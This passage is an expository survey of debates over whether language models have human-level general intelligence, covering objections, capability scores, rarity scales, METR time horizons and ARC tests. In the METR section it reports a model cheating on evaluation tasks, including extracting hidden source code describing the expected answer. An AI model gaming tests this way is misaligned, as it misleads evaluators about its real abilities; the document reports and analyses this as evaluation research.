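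These tiers are based on a system's best work, whereas Morris and colleagues rate a system by the level it maintains across most tasks. A model with olympiad medals and a very poor memory could therefore meet Chen and colleagues' standard for human-level intelligence but fall short of Competent AGI, even if both groups agreed about what it can do. David Duffy, a reader of Daily Nous, compares the models' weaknesses to neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which damages memory, and doesn't think they rule out general intelligence. The comparison supports Chen and colleagues, but someone who can't remember this morning's meeting would struggle to keep most jobs, so their conclusion doesn't show that a machine meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

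The philosopher Kenny Easwaran singles out the assumption that people have general intelligence, which LeCun and others deny. Their denial does little to weaken the argument, because Chen states the conclusion for Johnson conditionally: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs [large language models] do too". Someone who thinks people are specialised could accept this and call the models specialised as well.

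### Bodies and oracles

To answer the objection that intelligence needs a body, Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who communicates only by radio and a brain kept alive in a vat. People would call both intelligent. They also mention the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. They conclude that requiring a body is a bias in favour of humans.

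Daniel Story, another reader of Daily Nous, replies that Chen and colleagues' own definition is about humans. If AGI means doing almost all the cognitive tasks that people do, and controlling a body is one of them, then the alien on the radio is intelligent but isn't an AGI. Chen and colleagues could say that moving isn't a cognitive task, but they would then have to separate cognitive tasks from other tasks, and Mitchell doubts anyone can do that. They could also rely only on breadth and depth and drop the requirement to do almost all human tasks. That would answer Story, but "human-level" would no longer specify which tasks the machine can do.

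Hawking is a weaker example than the alien. Will Conner points out on the same page that Hawking had a body and made his own decisions. Hawking's case, like that of the patient on a ventilator, shows that someone can lose most movement and keep his intelligence, but it doesn't show that intelligence could develop without a body. Chen and colleagues can answer that they are judging what the models can do now, regardless of how the models came to do it.

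On agency, they concede that language models don't set their own goals and that even programs that write software usually wait for a user to start them. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as giving accurate answers but speaking only when asked. They say such an oracle would be intelligent, and that autonomy matters for moral responsibility rather than for intelligence. Conner finds this argument too hasty. He thinks it plausible that general intelligence includes forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them flexibly, and the oracle example doesn't refute that.

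An oracle that only answers questions would do perfectly in a quiz, but it couldn't do all the work of running a shop for a year. Much of that work is noticing things nobody has asked about, such as a supplier who has started delivering late. If the owner had to think of every question, the owner would be doing that part of the job. The definition in OpenAI's charter requires highly autonomous systems, so an oracle would fail it however good its answers were. Whether agency is necessary therefore depends on which tasks a definition includes.

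### Replies that dispute the evidence

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to defining intelligence by results. A table listing a suitable reply to every possible typed conversation could do any task that needs only a keyboard, but no one would call the table intelligent. This refutes the common definition from which Chen and colleagues start. It weakens their inference less, because Maudlin accepts that the table might have to be larger than the visible universe, so such a table can't explain the success of real models. He adds that language models are proof that an unintelligent system can be smaller than that, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

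Maudlin has a better argument, which uses an analogy with apples. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but if she learns that many people have been making imitation apples, the same glance should convince her less. Maudlin thinks that a fair inference from test results must likewise use our knowledge that people grew up and went to school, while a large team of engineers built the models. He is right that this knowledge can change the value of a test result. But the shopper should respond by cutting the apple open rather than concluding that it is wax, and we should likewise examine the models more closely before judging them.

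Salvaggio (2026) makes the suspicion more specific in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. He argues that engineers build language models to produce text that looks like the work of a thinking person, so treating that appearance as evidence of thought is circular. He makes an exception for programming, where the code either runs or doesn't. In other tasks, he thinks, the words are supposed to convey something, and a model can write sentences that console a lonely person without being company for them. His objection therefore applies only to tasks where imitation can pass for success, and does not affect scores on tasks like programming.

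Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus put their objection in the title of their letter to *Nature*, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026). In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that high scores on familiar tests don't show that a system can cope with new situations, because companies train models on the tests themselves or on similar material. They cite a medical study in which models stayed accurate when important information was missing but became unstable after slight changes to the questions. The models' accuracy without that information suggests that they were relying on something else.

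They add that similar behaviour can come from different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even ones they had never seen. The critics don't think this shows the birds could reason flexibly about people. They also compared how people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The two often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people withheld judgment while models tended to answer confidently.

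This last result is a difference in performance. If the task is to say how reliable a source is and how sure one is, the models did worse than the people. That is a reason to doubt that they are human-level at that task, and the doubt would go away if later models learned to withhold judgment. The title makes a stronger claim, that a statistical method can't amount to intelligence whatever it achieves. Neither the pigeons nor the news sources support that claim, because in both cases the doubt is about something the pigeon or the model may not be able to do.

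Some of their other evidence is indirect, such as an economist's estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, and a report that few companies earned much from AI. But companies can be slow to use what a machine can already do, which is why Morris and colleagues define AGI by ability rather than use. We also can't tell from these figures what newer models can do.

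Each side in the dispute over what AGI means has kept part of the term's early meaning. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the original meaning, which they say stressed flexibility in new situations. According to Burnell and colleagues, the book that gave the field its name did describe systems that could learn to solve problems unknown when the systems were made. But Morris and colleagues report that Legg and Goertzel, who popularised the term, described a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people typically can.

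None of these critics' arguments depend on P4. Maudlin and Salvaggio doubt that good answers are evidence of a mind. Quattrociocchi and colleagues find that machines fall short of a standard of flexible competence that people meet, and this comparison requires a common standard.

### Replies that question the comparison

Another letter to *Nature* comes closer to P4. In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as two black boxes, systems known only by their outputs. He calls this symmetry "fictitious". We got the concept of intelligence from people, and although we don't fully know how their minds work, we do know how language models work, because engineers built them to predict the next piece of text. That mechanism is enough, he argues, to explain what they write without adding intelligence. In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*,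 he adds that our ignorance about human thought doesn't mean we are equally ignorant about our own machines.

But one explanation doesn't always exclude another. We can explain every move Deep Blue made against Kasparov by its program, and Deep Blue still played chess well. Knowing that a model predicts text also doesn't explain how it gets a new equation right. Bergen told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such systems.

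Vannacci would accept that a machine had general intelligence only if its known mechanism couldn't fully explain its behaviour. If neuroscientists one day explained all human behaviour by the workings of neurons, people would fail the same test. He can reply that people are exempt because the concept of general intelligence comes from them. But then a machine could fail just because its builders understood it well, which has nothing to do with how well it thinks.

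He also says that artificial general intelligence isn't impossible in principle, so he doesn't make P4's claim that people and machines can never share a scale. He claims that the same answer is good evidence of intelligence in a person and poor evidence in a machine. Someone who agreed could still compare how many answers each got right.

Two other replies challenge the idea of a human level. In one, a commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, calls "human intelligence" incoherent. The commenter compares it to the word "game", which the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein thought no single definition could capture. If aliens arrived whose favourite pastime was staring at a rock, people could argue for ever about whether it was a game. But the commenter admits that we use such words successfully all the time, so a word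 can fail to settle a strange new case and still have meaning in ordinary ones. Even without settling whether staring at a rock is a game, we could compare how long aliens and humans can do it.

The blog post *Turing cycles* calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities" and concludes that the answer to Chen and colleagues' question may be yes in one sense and no in another. This view rejects a single scale for intelligence as a whole, which is part of what P4 claims, but allows a separate scale for each ability. A capability profile would express this view in numbers.

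Another commenter on Leiter Reports says the claim about AI is like firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its speed and path with a bird's, and announcing that we have achieved flight. The commenter suggests that a fair test would give the person and the machine the same energy and space. But we can already compare the cannonball with the bird, both on speed, where the cannonball is better, and on steering and landing safely, which it can't do. Limiting energy would make the test harder for machines without making the comparison impossible. A model could match a person's exam score when running in a data centre and score far lower on the 20 watts or so that a human brain uses, and both results would be correct for their conditions.

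## Scores and scales that use people as the yardstick

P4 is the claim that no single scale measures both people and machines. The most direct way to refute it is to build one, and researchers have tried to do so using tests or units based on people. One group scores machines on abilities taken from human intelligence tests. Another grades questions by how many of the world's people could answer them, and a third grades tasks by how long skilled people take to complete them.

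### Ten abilities from intelligence tests

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as broad and as skilled as that of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the basis of most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory over a century by studying how people's scores on different tests correlate. It puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

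Kevin McGrew, who combined two older theories into this one, is among the co-authors. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that an earlier list of his has 16 broad abilities, and that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. They wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. They arranged the rest into ten abilities worth ten points each, and scored two of OpenAI's models:

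| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
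| Long-term memory storage | Summarise a story the user showed it yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Trace a path to the centre of a pictured maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Write down a recorded talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

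In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only these two models, so the table does not show how the newest systems perform.

A total of 100, the supposed human level, describes an idealised person. Hendrycks and colleagues say it stands for someone who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than having a degree. Their sample questions ask for the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and many good lawyers would miss both. GPT-5's score of 57 therefore doesn't mean it had 57 per cent of a typical graduate's abilities. Someone would have to give graduates the same tests to find out how far behind them it was.

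Hendrycks and colleagues gave the abilities equal weight to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. The weights within each ability are just as open to question. For example, planning is worth one point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly, which they test by having the system draw circles for 20 seconds.

The total also depends on how the abilities are divided. McGrew's list of 16 treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as a single ability, but Hendrycks and colleagues count them separately, which doubles their combined weight. If we merged them and weighted the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5's total would rise from 57 to 61. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but gives half of its generality score to sensorimotor ability (perception and movement). A system that scored zero there couldn't get more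 than 50 per cent, however well it reasoned.

Aguilera Briones credits the definition with taking its structure from an established theory, because this makes it harder to move the threshold to suit a particular machine. But he points out that whoever applies it still has to decide how to adapt the tests, weight the abilities and combine the scores. The definition also doesn't specify whether a machine may wait for a prompt, which was the difficulty with the oracle.

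A further question is what counts as having an ability. A language model with no long-term memory can reread a transcript of earlier conversations before it answers. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn against mistaking them for real breadth. A machine that finds an address in yesterday's transcript still gives the right address, so if they object to the method itself, their definition is partly about human-like intelligence. But they also argue that rereading is inefficient and fails when work needs weeks of accumulated context. A tester could check this claim about results by setting a task that lasts for weeks.

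### When strengths can't make up for weaknesses

Hendrycks and colleagues compare overall intelligence to an engine's horsepower, which is limited by the engine's weakest parts. The comparison counts against their own total, which averages scores for separate abilities. An engineer measures the output of the whole engine, because an engine with nine excellent parts and no fuel pump produces no power. The researchers acknowledge that a system could score 90 and remember nothing from one day to the next, so they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

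Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average with a power mean. For *n* abilities with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, it is

*M*(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

The exponent *p* controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. When *p* is −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, which is *n* divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals. As *p* falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

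With equal weights on every test, the made-up machine that scored 90, 85 and 20 has a power mean of 65 when *p* is 1, about 53 when *p* is 0 and about 41 when *p* is −1. The person who scored 60 on all three tests has a power mean of 60 for any *p*. The machine therefore ranks above the person when *p* is 1 and below when *p* is 0 or −1, although the scores and weights are the same.

Applied to the published profiles, with each ability as a percentage, the formula gives these totals:

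| Exponent | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with the two long-term memory abilities merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 1 | 27 | 57 | 61 |
| *p* = 0 | 0 | 0 | 54 |
| *p* = −1 | 0 | 0 | 46 |

With an exponent of 1 (the arithmetic mean), GPT-5 scores more than twice as high as GPT-4. With an exponent of 0 (the geometric mean) or −1 (the harmonic mean), a single zero makes the whole score zero, so the two models tie and GPT-5's large gains in mathematics and reasoning don't affect the result. But merging the storage and retrieval scores, which doesn't change any of GPT-5's answers, raises its geometric mean from 0 to 54.

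Fourati's own figures for GPT-5 are 58, 16 and 0, based on a slightly different total. The 16 is a geometric mean, which a single zero would reduce to zero, so Fourati replaces every zero with a millionth of the full score. The result depends heavily on that choice, since a hundredth would give about 39 and a trillionth about 4.

A geometric mean also needs a zero that isn't arbitrary. GPT-5's zero for memory storage means it failed the tests in that group, and adding an easier test that it could pass would remove the zero. Fourati's preferred measure averages the results for all exponents from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7 and GPT-5 a score of 24. Fourati supports the measure by noting that these scores are closer to the models' percentages on two hard reasoning tests than the ordinary averages are. This is weak evidence, since easier tests would have produced higher percentages.

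Fourati also applies the geometric mean within each ability. This lowers GPT-5's reasoning score from 70 per cent to 19, because the model scored zero on adaptation, which is worth one of the ability's ten points. By this method, a tone-deaf professor who scored zero on musical judgement, also worth one point in ten, would get only about 25 per cent for hearing, even with full marks on the other parts. If testers divided abilities finely enough, nearly everyone would score zero on some part.

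Whether a weakness should count this heavily depends on what the system is for. An accountant can do her job without musical judgement, but not if she forgets her clients every night. So no exponent or set of weights is correct for intelligence in general. Hendrycks and colleagues show how a person and a machine can have scores for the same ability, which is enough to refute P4 for that ability. But their total score gives an overall ranking only for people who accept their choices about grouping, weights and averaging.

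### How many people could answer

A point in mathematics needn't mean the same as a point in general knowledge. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to solve this problem with a unit based on rarity. The level of a test question is

*L* = −log_*B*(*p*)

Here *p* is the share of the world's population that would answer correctly, and *B* is the base of the logarithm. Going up one level divides that share by *B*. If *B* is 10, a question everyone can answer is at level 0, one that 10 per cent can answer is at level 1, and one that 1 per cent can answer is at level 2. If *B* is 32, the question that 1 per cent can answer is at level 1.33 (ln 100 ÷ ln 32), and a level 2 question is one that one person in 1,024 can answer.

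The different bases are needed because the levels began as written descriptions. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced a method called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which has a set of descriptions for each of 18 dimensions, such as attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. A language model uses these descriptions to rate how much of each dimension a test question demands, from 0 to 5 or more. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) explains that these are the demands a fully competent solver would have to meet, so the ratings don't depend on who takes the test. Testers can then measure which levels an AI system can handle on each dimension.

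The descriptions don't show whether level 3 in attention is as hard for people as level 3 in knowledge. Romero and colleagues therefore compared the ratings with estimates of how many people would succeed, and fitted a base to each dimension or group of dimensions:

| Dimension | Fitted base | Share of people who could still succeed one level higher |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (how long a task takes) | 32 | 3 per cent |
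| Attention | 17 | 6 per cent |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 20 per cent |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 63 per cent |

Moving up one level in volume therefore excludes nearly everyone who could manage the level below, while moving up one in comprehension excludes fewer than half. Testers can use the fitted bases to convert all the levels into the same unit. Romero and colleagues conclude that, compared with people, current AI is stronger in knowledge than in the other dimensions. Some of the fits are poor, though. For understanding other minds, more people could answer the questions rated harder than the ones rated easier. Romero and colleagues attribute this to having too few hard questions.

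#### Asking language models about people

Nobody has given these questions to a random sample of the world's population. Romero and colleagues used results from groups that other researchers had tested, such as 15-year-old pupils in 57 countries and British adults aged 40 to 69. They then asked five language models to estimate how everyone else would do.

One question, about a man's footprints, gives the formula *n*/*P* = 140, where *n* is the number of steps he takes per minute and *P* is the length of each step in metres, and asks how fast he walks if his steps are 0.8 metres long. He takes 112 steps a minute (140 × 0.8), so he covers 89.6 metres a minute, or about 5.4 kilometres an hour. Nineteen per cent of the pupils answered correctly. The language model had to estimate the chance that a person chosen at random from anywhere in the world would do so, allowing for age, health, schooling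 and how much people forget after leaving school.

To check such estimates, Romero and colleagues gave the models the success rate of one subgroup of test-takers, such as women, and asked for the rate of the whole group. The models' mean error was 3 to 4 percentage points on ICAR, a free set of reasoning tests, and 12 to 16 points on TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science.

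A simpler method is to assume that the whole group does exactly as well as the part. This gives a mean error of about 0.07 on ICAR and 0.13 on TIMSS. The language models roughly halved that error on ICAR, but on TIMSS only two of the five beat it, and only slightly. All five were also worse at ranking the TIMSS questions by difficulty.

Even the good results on ICAR come from an easier problem than estimating results for the world's population, since part of a tested group tends to resemble the whole group it belongs to. About three-quarters of the nearly 97,000 people in the original ICAR sample lived in the United States, and most were students, whereas the world's population includes infants, people with dementia and people who never went to school. The estimates for the world also can't be checked, because nobody knows the true results. On the ICAR questions, one model's estimates for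 the world differed from the results of the people tested by 17 percentage points on average, and another's by 34. The world may well differ from the people tested, but at most one of these models can be right about the size of the difference.

On TIMSS, the models' estimates had a correlation of about 0.59 with the real results in a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, but only 0.02 in a group that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues see this as a sign that the errors follow cultural distance and aren't random. They may be right, but a scale for the whole world can't rely on estimates that fail outside the English-speaking countries, where most people live.

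A small average error can also hide large errors at the top of the scale. If the true share is 50 per cent and a model estimates 47, the question's level in base 10 changes by only 0.03. If the true share is 4 per cent and the model estimates 1, the same three-point error changes the level by 0.6. The method is therefore most sensitive to error on hard questions, which matter most for comparing people with advanced AI.

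Using language models to set the scale that will measure them may also seem circular. Romero and colleagues reply that we could define a unit of length by the average human foot and then use it to measure feet. The reply is logically sound, but the average has to come from measuring feet, and asking a language model is more like asking a well-read friend to guess it. Testing more people in more countries would remedy this by improving the estimates without changing the formula.

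#### What rarity measures

Even with better data, rarity would not be the same as difficulty. Any Finnish four-year-old can say what a spoon is called in Finnish, but only about one person in 1,600 speaks the language, which would put the question at about level 3.2 in base 10. Separate dimensions are useful here because they let Romero and colleagues classify the question as a demand for knowledge rather than reasoning. Still, a high level may show only that few people have had the chance to learn something.

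The scale gives "human level" a definite place. Half of the world's people can answer a question at level 0.3 in base 10, so a machine that can handle level 0.3 roughly matches the median person on that dimension. This is a low standard, since the population includes infants. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that it may be easier for AI to reach than the level of healthy, educated adults, but say that testers can place any group of people on the same scale. A question that only one living person can answer is at about level 9.9, and one that nobody can answer has no level, so the scale can't rank two machines that have both surpassed everyone.

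If the estimates were accurate, this would be a common unit, contrary to P4. It would make different abilities comparable in one respect, how rare they are among people. A machine at level 3 in logic and level 1 in attention would have a rarer ability in logic than in attention, but it wouldn't have three times as much of anything.

### How long people take

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, grades tasks by how long skilled people take to do them. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. It usually sets the task's length as the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI system on each task, typically six times.

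A system's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which it would succeed half the time. To find it, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for probabilities, to the system's successes and failures. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* adds that the curve depends on the logarithm of human time, so each doubling counts as an equal step. One way to write it is

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* × (log₂ *t* − log₂ *h*)))

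where *t* is the time people take, *h* is the horizon and *b* is how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is 0 and the probability is one half. Suppose that a system has a horizon of two hours and that *b* is 0.6. It would succeed on 65 per cent of one-hour tasks and 35 per cent of four-hour tasks, and its 80 per cent horizon would be about 24 minutes.

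The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though readers often mistake it for the time a system can work alone. AI systems usually finish the tasks they complete much faster than people do. The scale also has no mark for the human level, because METR uses people only to supply the unit and doesn't give them a horizon of their own. Someone could set people the same tasks with a deadline and fit the same curve, but the result would depend on the deadline. A two-hour horizon therefore places a system on a scale of task length and doesn't directly compare it with people.

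#### Does an hour always mean the same?

The time a task takes people works as a unit only if longer tasks are also harder for machines. This is broadly true of METR's tasks, but length leaves a lot unexplained. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, yet among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

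Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to check how the time a task takes people relates to its difficulty for AI. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly any harder for the systems than tasks that take two minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Longer horizons still indicate more capable systems, but a horizon that doubles at a steady rate needn't mean that ability is growing steadily.

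The results don't depend heavily on which tasks of this kind METR chooses. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks, and most of the new estimates fell within the earlier margins of error.

#### Three horizons for one model

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more attempts to cheat than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon depends on how METR scores such attempts:

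| Cheating attempts count as | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR leaves them out) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other test results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

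When there are few long tasks, a handful of decisions about cheating can determine the result, so the same runs can produce such different horizons. Suppose a model tries ten tasks that each take people 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 80 per cent if it counts as success, and 60 per cent (three out of five) if METR leaves out the attempts that involved cheating. With the same curve as before (*b* = 0.6), these rates give horizons of about 6, 79 and 26 hours.

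METR's usual scoring rule is right for measuring what the model achieved, because following the task's rules is part of the task. A student who copies the answers fails the exam even if every answer is correct. But the student might have passed without copying, so METR's rule can underestimate what a model is capable of. Leaving out the attempts that broke the task's rules doesn't solve this, because METR then has no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

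#### Longer and messier tasks

In May 2026, METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding.

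The same month, the writer Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters expect too much because they extend METR's trend to real research. He cites data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, which show that systems manage only much shorter tasks in practice, and he thinks the gap is growing.

METR's own account of the horizon supports part of this criticism. Its tasks have clear instructions and mostly a result that a computer can check, while real work often has neither. METR compares the people whose completion times it uses to new employees, who would need longer than someone familiar with the project. It also expects horizons for different kinds of paid work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A system might have a horizon of ten hours for programming and a few minutes for some other job, so a complete description would again be a profile,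 with a horizon for each kind of work. Time puts these horizons on a common scale, as rarity does for the scores in Romero and colleagues' work, but it doesn't determine how much each should count.

### Do these scales measure living cognition?

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from what they call "Self-Sustaining AI", which can operate indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence. They say either could arrive first. A bacterium already does something like all three, but it would score nothing on their ten abilities. On their definitions, the ability to sustain oneself is neither necessary nor sufficient for general intelligence. Adding perception and movement, as *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* does, wouldn't change this, because a robot can catch a ball without having to sustain itself.

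Romero and colleagues state that their scales measure the probability of success at specific tasks, "not sentience, agency, or general human worth". One of their dimensions, volume, depends on how long a fully competent person would take without interruptions, so it excludes time spent on bodily needs such as eating and sleeping.

A defender of the strong reading of P2 can therefore accept all these measurements and still deny that the machines have any cognition, but the denial doesn't change the scores.

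METR's new tasks come closer to testing what Jaeger thinks only organisms can do, deciding what matters when nobody has defined the problem. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results fit Jaeger's view, but Newsroom America mentions a simpler explanation. Companies improve their models by rewarding success, which is harder when success is vague or slow to confirm than when a computer can check the answer. If better training closes the gap while the machines still have nothing to lose, this explanation will look stronger than Jaeger's.

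## Definitions by how fast a system learns

Scores and time horizons measure what a system can already do. Some researchers think intelligence is the ability to gain new skills, so they measure how much practice a system needs before it can do something unfamiliar. This definition fits living things better, because an animal with fixed skills is in trouble when its surroundings change.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

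In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argues that developers can buy a high score on any task they know about in advance. They can write the solution into a program, or train the program on as many examples as it takes. Neither shows that the program could cope with a task they hadn't foreseen. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how well a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into new skill. For a single task, his measure is roughly

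value of the task × skill reached × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

A system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks. Three of the terms refer to the shortest program that does the task well enough:

- Priors are the share of that program's information that the learner has at the start.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the learner receives while practising, measured against the same total. Noise and repetition of what it already knows add nothing.
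- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the program that is still missing once someone combines the learner's starting knowledge with the simplest rule that fits its training examples.

Chollet illustrates the last term with points on a line. A learner finds out that −0.75 is a "no" and 0.15 is a "yes". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are "yes", but it fails if −0.1 also turns out to be a "yes".

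Suppose that two people and a program learn an unfamiliar board game to the same standard. The figures are made up, with value and skill set to 1 for all three:

| Learner | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick student | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Slow student | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| Program with built-in strategy | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.43 |

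The slow student starts with as much knowledge as the quick one but needs twice as much information from practice. The program practises least but scores lowest because its developers supplied most of the solution. A program that started with the whole solution would score zero, however well it played.

Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's aim of one scale for every possible agent. He thinks a fair comparison needs a shared range of tasks, a level of skill that both systems can reach, and similar priors, and that human tasks are the only range we can assess for now. He therefore still compares machines with people, but on how fast they learn instead of how skilled they are. Like Legg and Hutter's measure, his depends on the lengths of shortest programs, which nobody can calculate in general.

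In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, one speaker doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is one sign of it. The doubt seems right, because a mathematician with severe amnesia may be unable to learn a new card game and still find the flaw in a proof. Chollet can say that her skill came from earlier learning, but most people would also call her intelligent for what she can do now.

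### Games without instructions

Chollet's paper introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, for example. The tasks need no language or school knowledge. They rely on assumptions Chollet considers innate, such as that objects don't suddenly vanish.

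Machines eventually did well at this. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the model of that name scored 97.5 per cent on the original test and 90.4 per cent on a harder successor. But the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, suspects that leading models had in effect been trained for them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), also from the foundation, reports that Google's Gemini 3 called the value 3 green and 6 magenta while solving a task. The test uses those same colours, but the prompt didn't name the test or say which number stood for which colour.

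The foundation's newest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small video games without instructions. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action, including clicking on a cell and undoing a move. Nobody explains what the actions do or how to win a level. The score depends on how many actions the player takes on first meeting the game. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and a machine takes *a*, the machine scores

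(*h* / *a*)²

up to a cap slightly above 1. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline therefore earns 25 per cent, and taking ten times as many earns 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one point and the fifth is worth five. A machine that matched the baseline on the first two levels, took twice as many actions on the third and got no further would earn 1 + 2 + 0.75 points out of 15, or 25 per cent.

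When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent in July. In September, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it can remember.

ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. OpenAI had already argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that this makes a large difference. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of one game, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with these settings.

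The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all play under the same conditions. The other harness seems fairer for comparing a model with a person, since people keep their train of thought from one move to the next. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard harness, which is a reasonable requirement for a product but not one that people have to meet.

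### What 100 per cent means

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. It paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games, with ten people on each, and kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Some people can therefore solve each game, but a typical person might not solve them all.

The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so people who got stuck don't affect it. A player who finishes every level in the baseline number of actions scores 100 per cent. One who takes a quarter more actions on every level would score 64 per cent, about the same as Astra on the standard harness. On the other harness, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

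ARC Prize says it was surprised that, once a leading model worked out a game's rules, the model generally needed about as many actions as a person. The organization had expected machines to need far more exploration than people, even in games they eventually solved.

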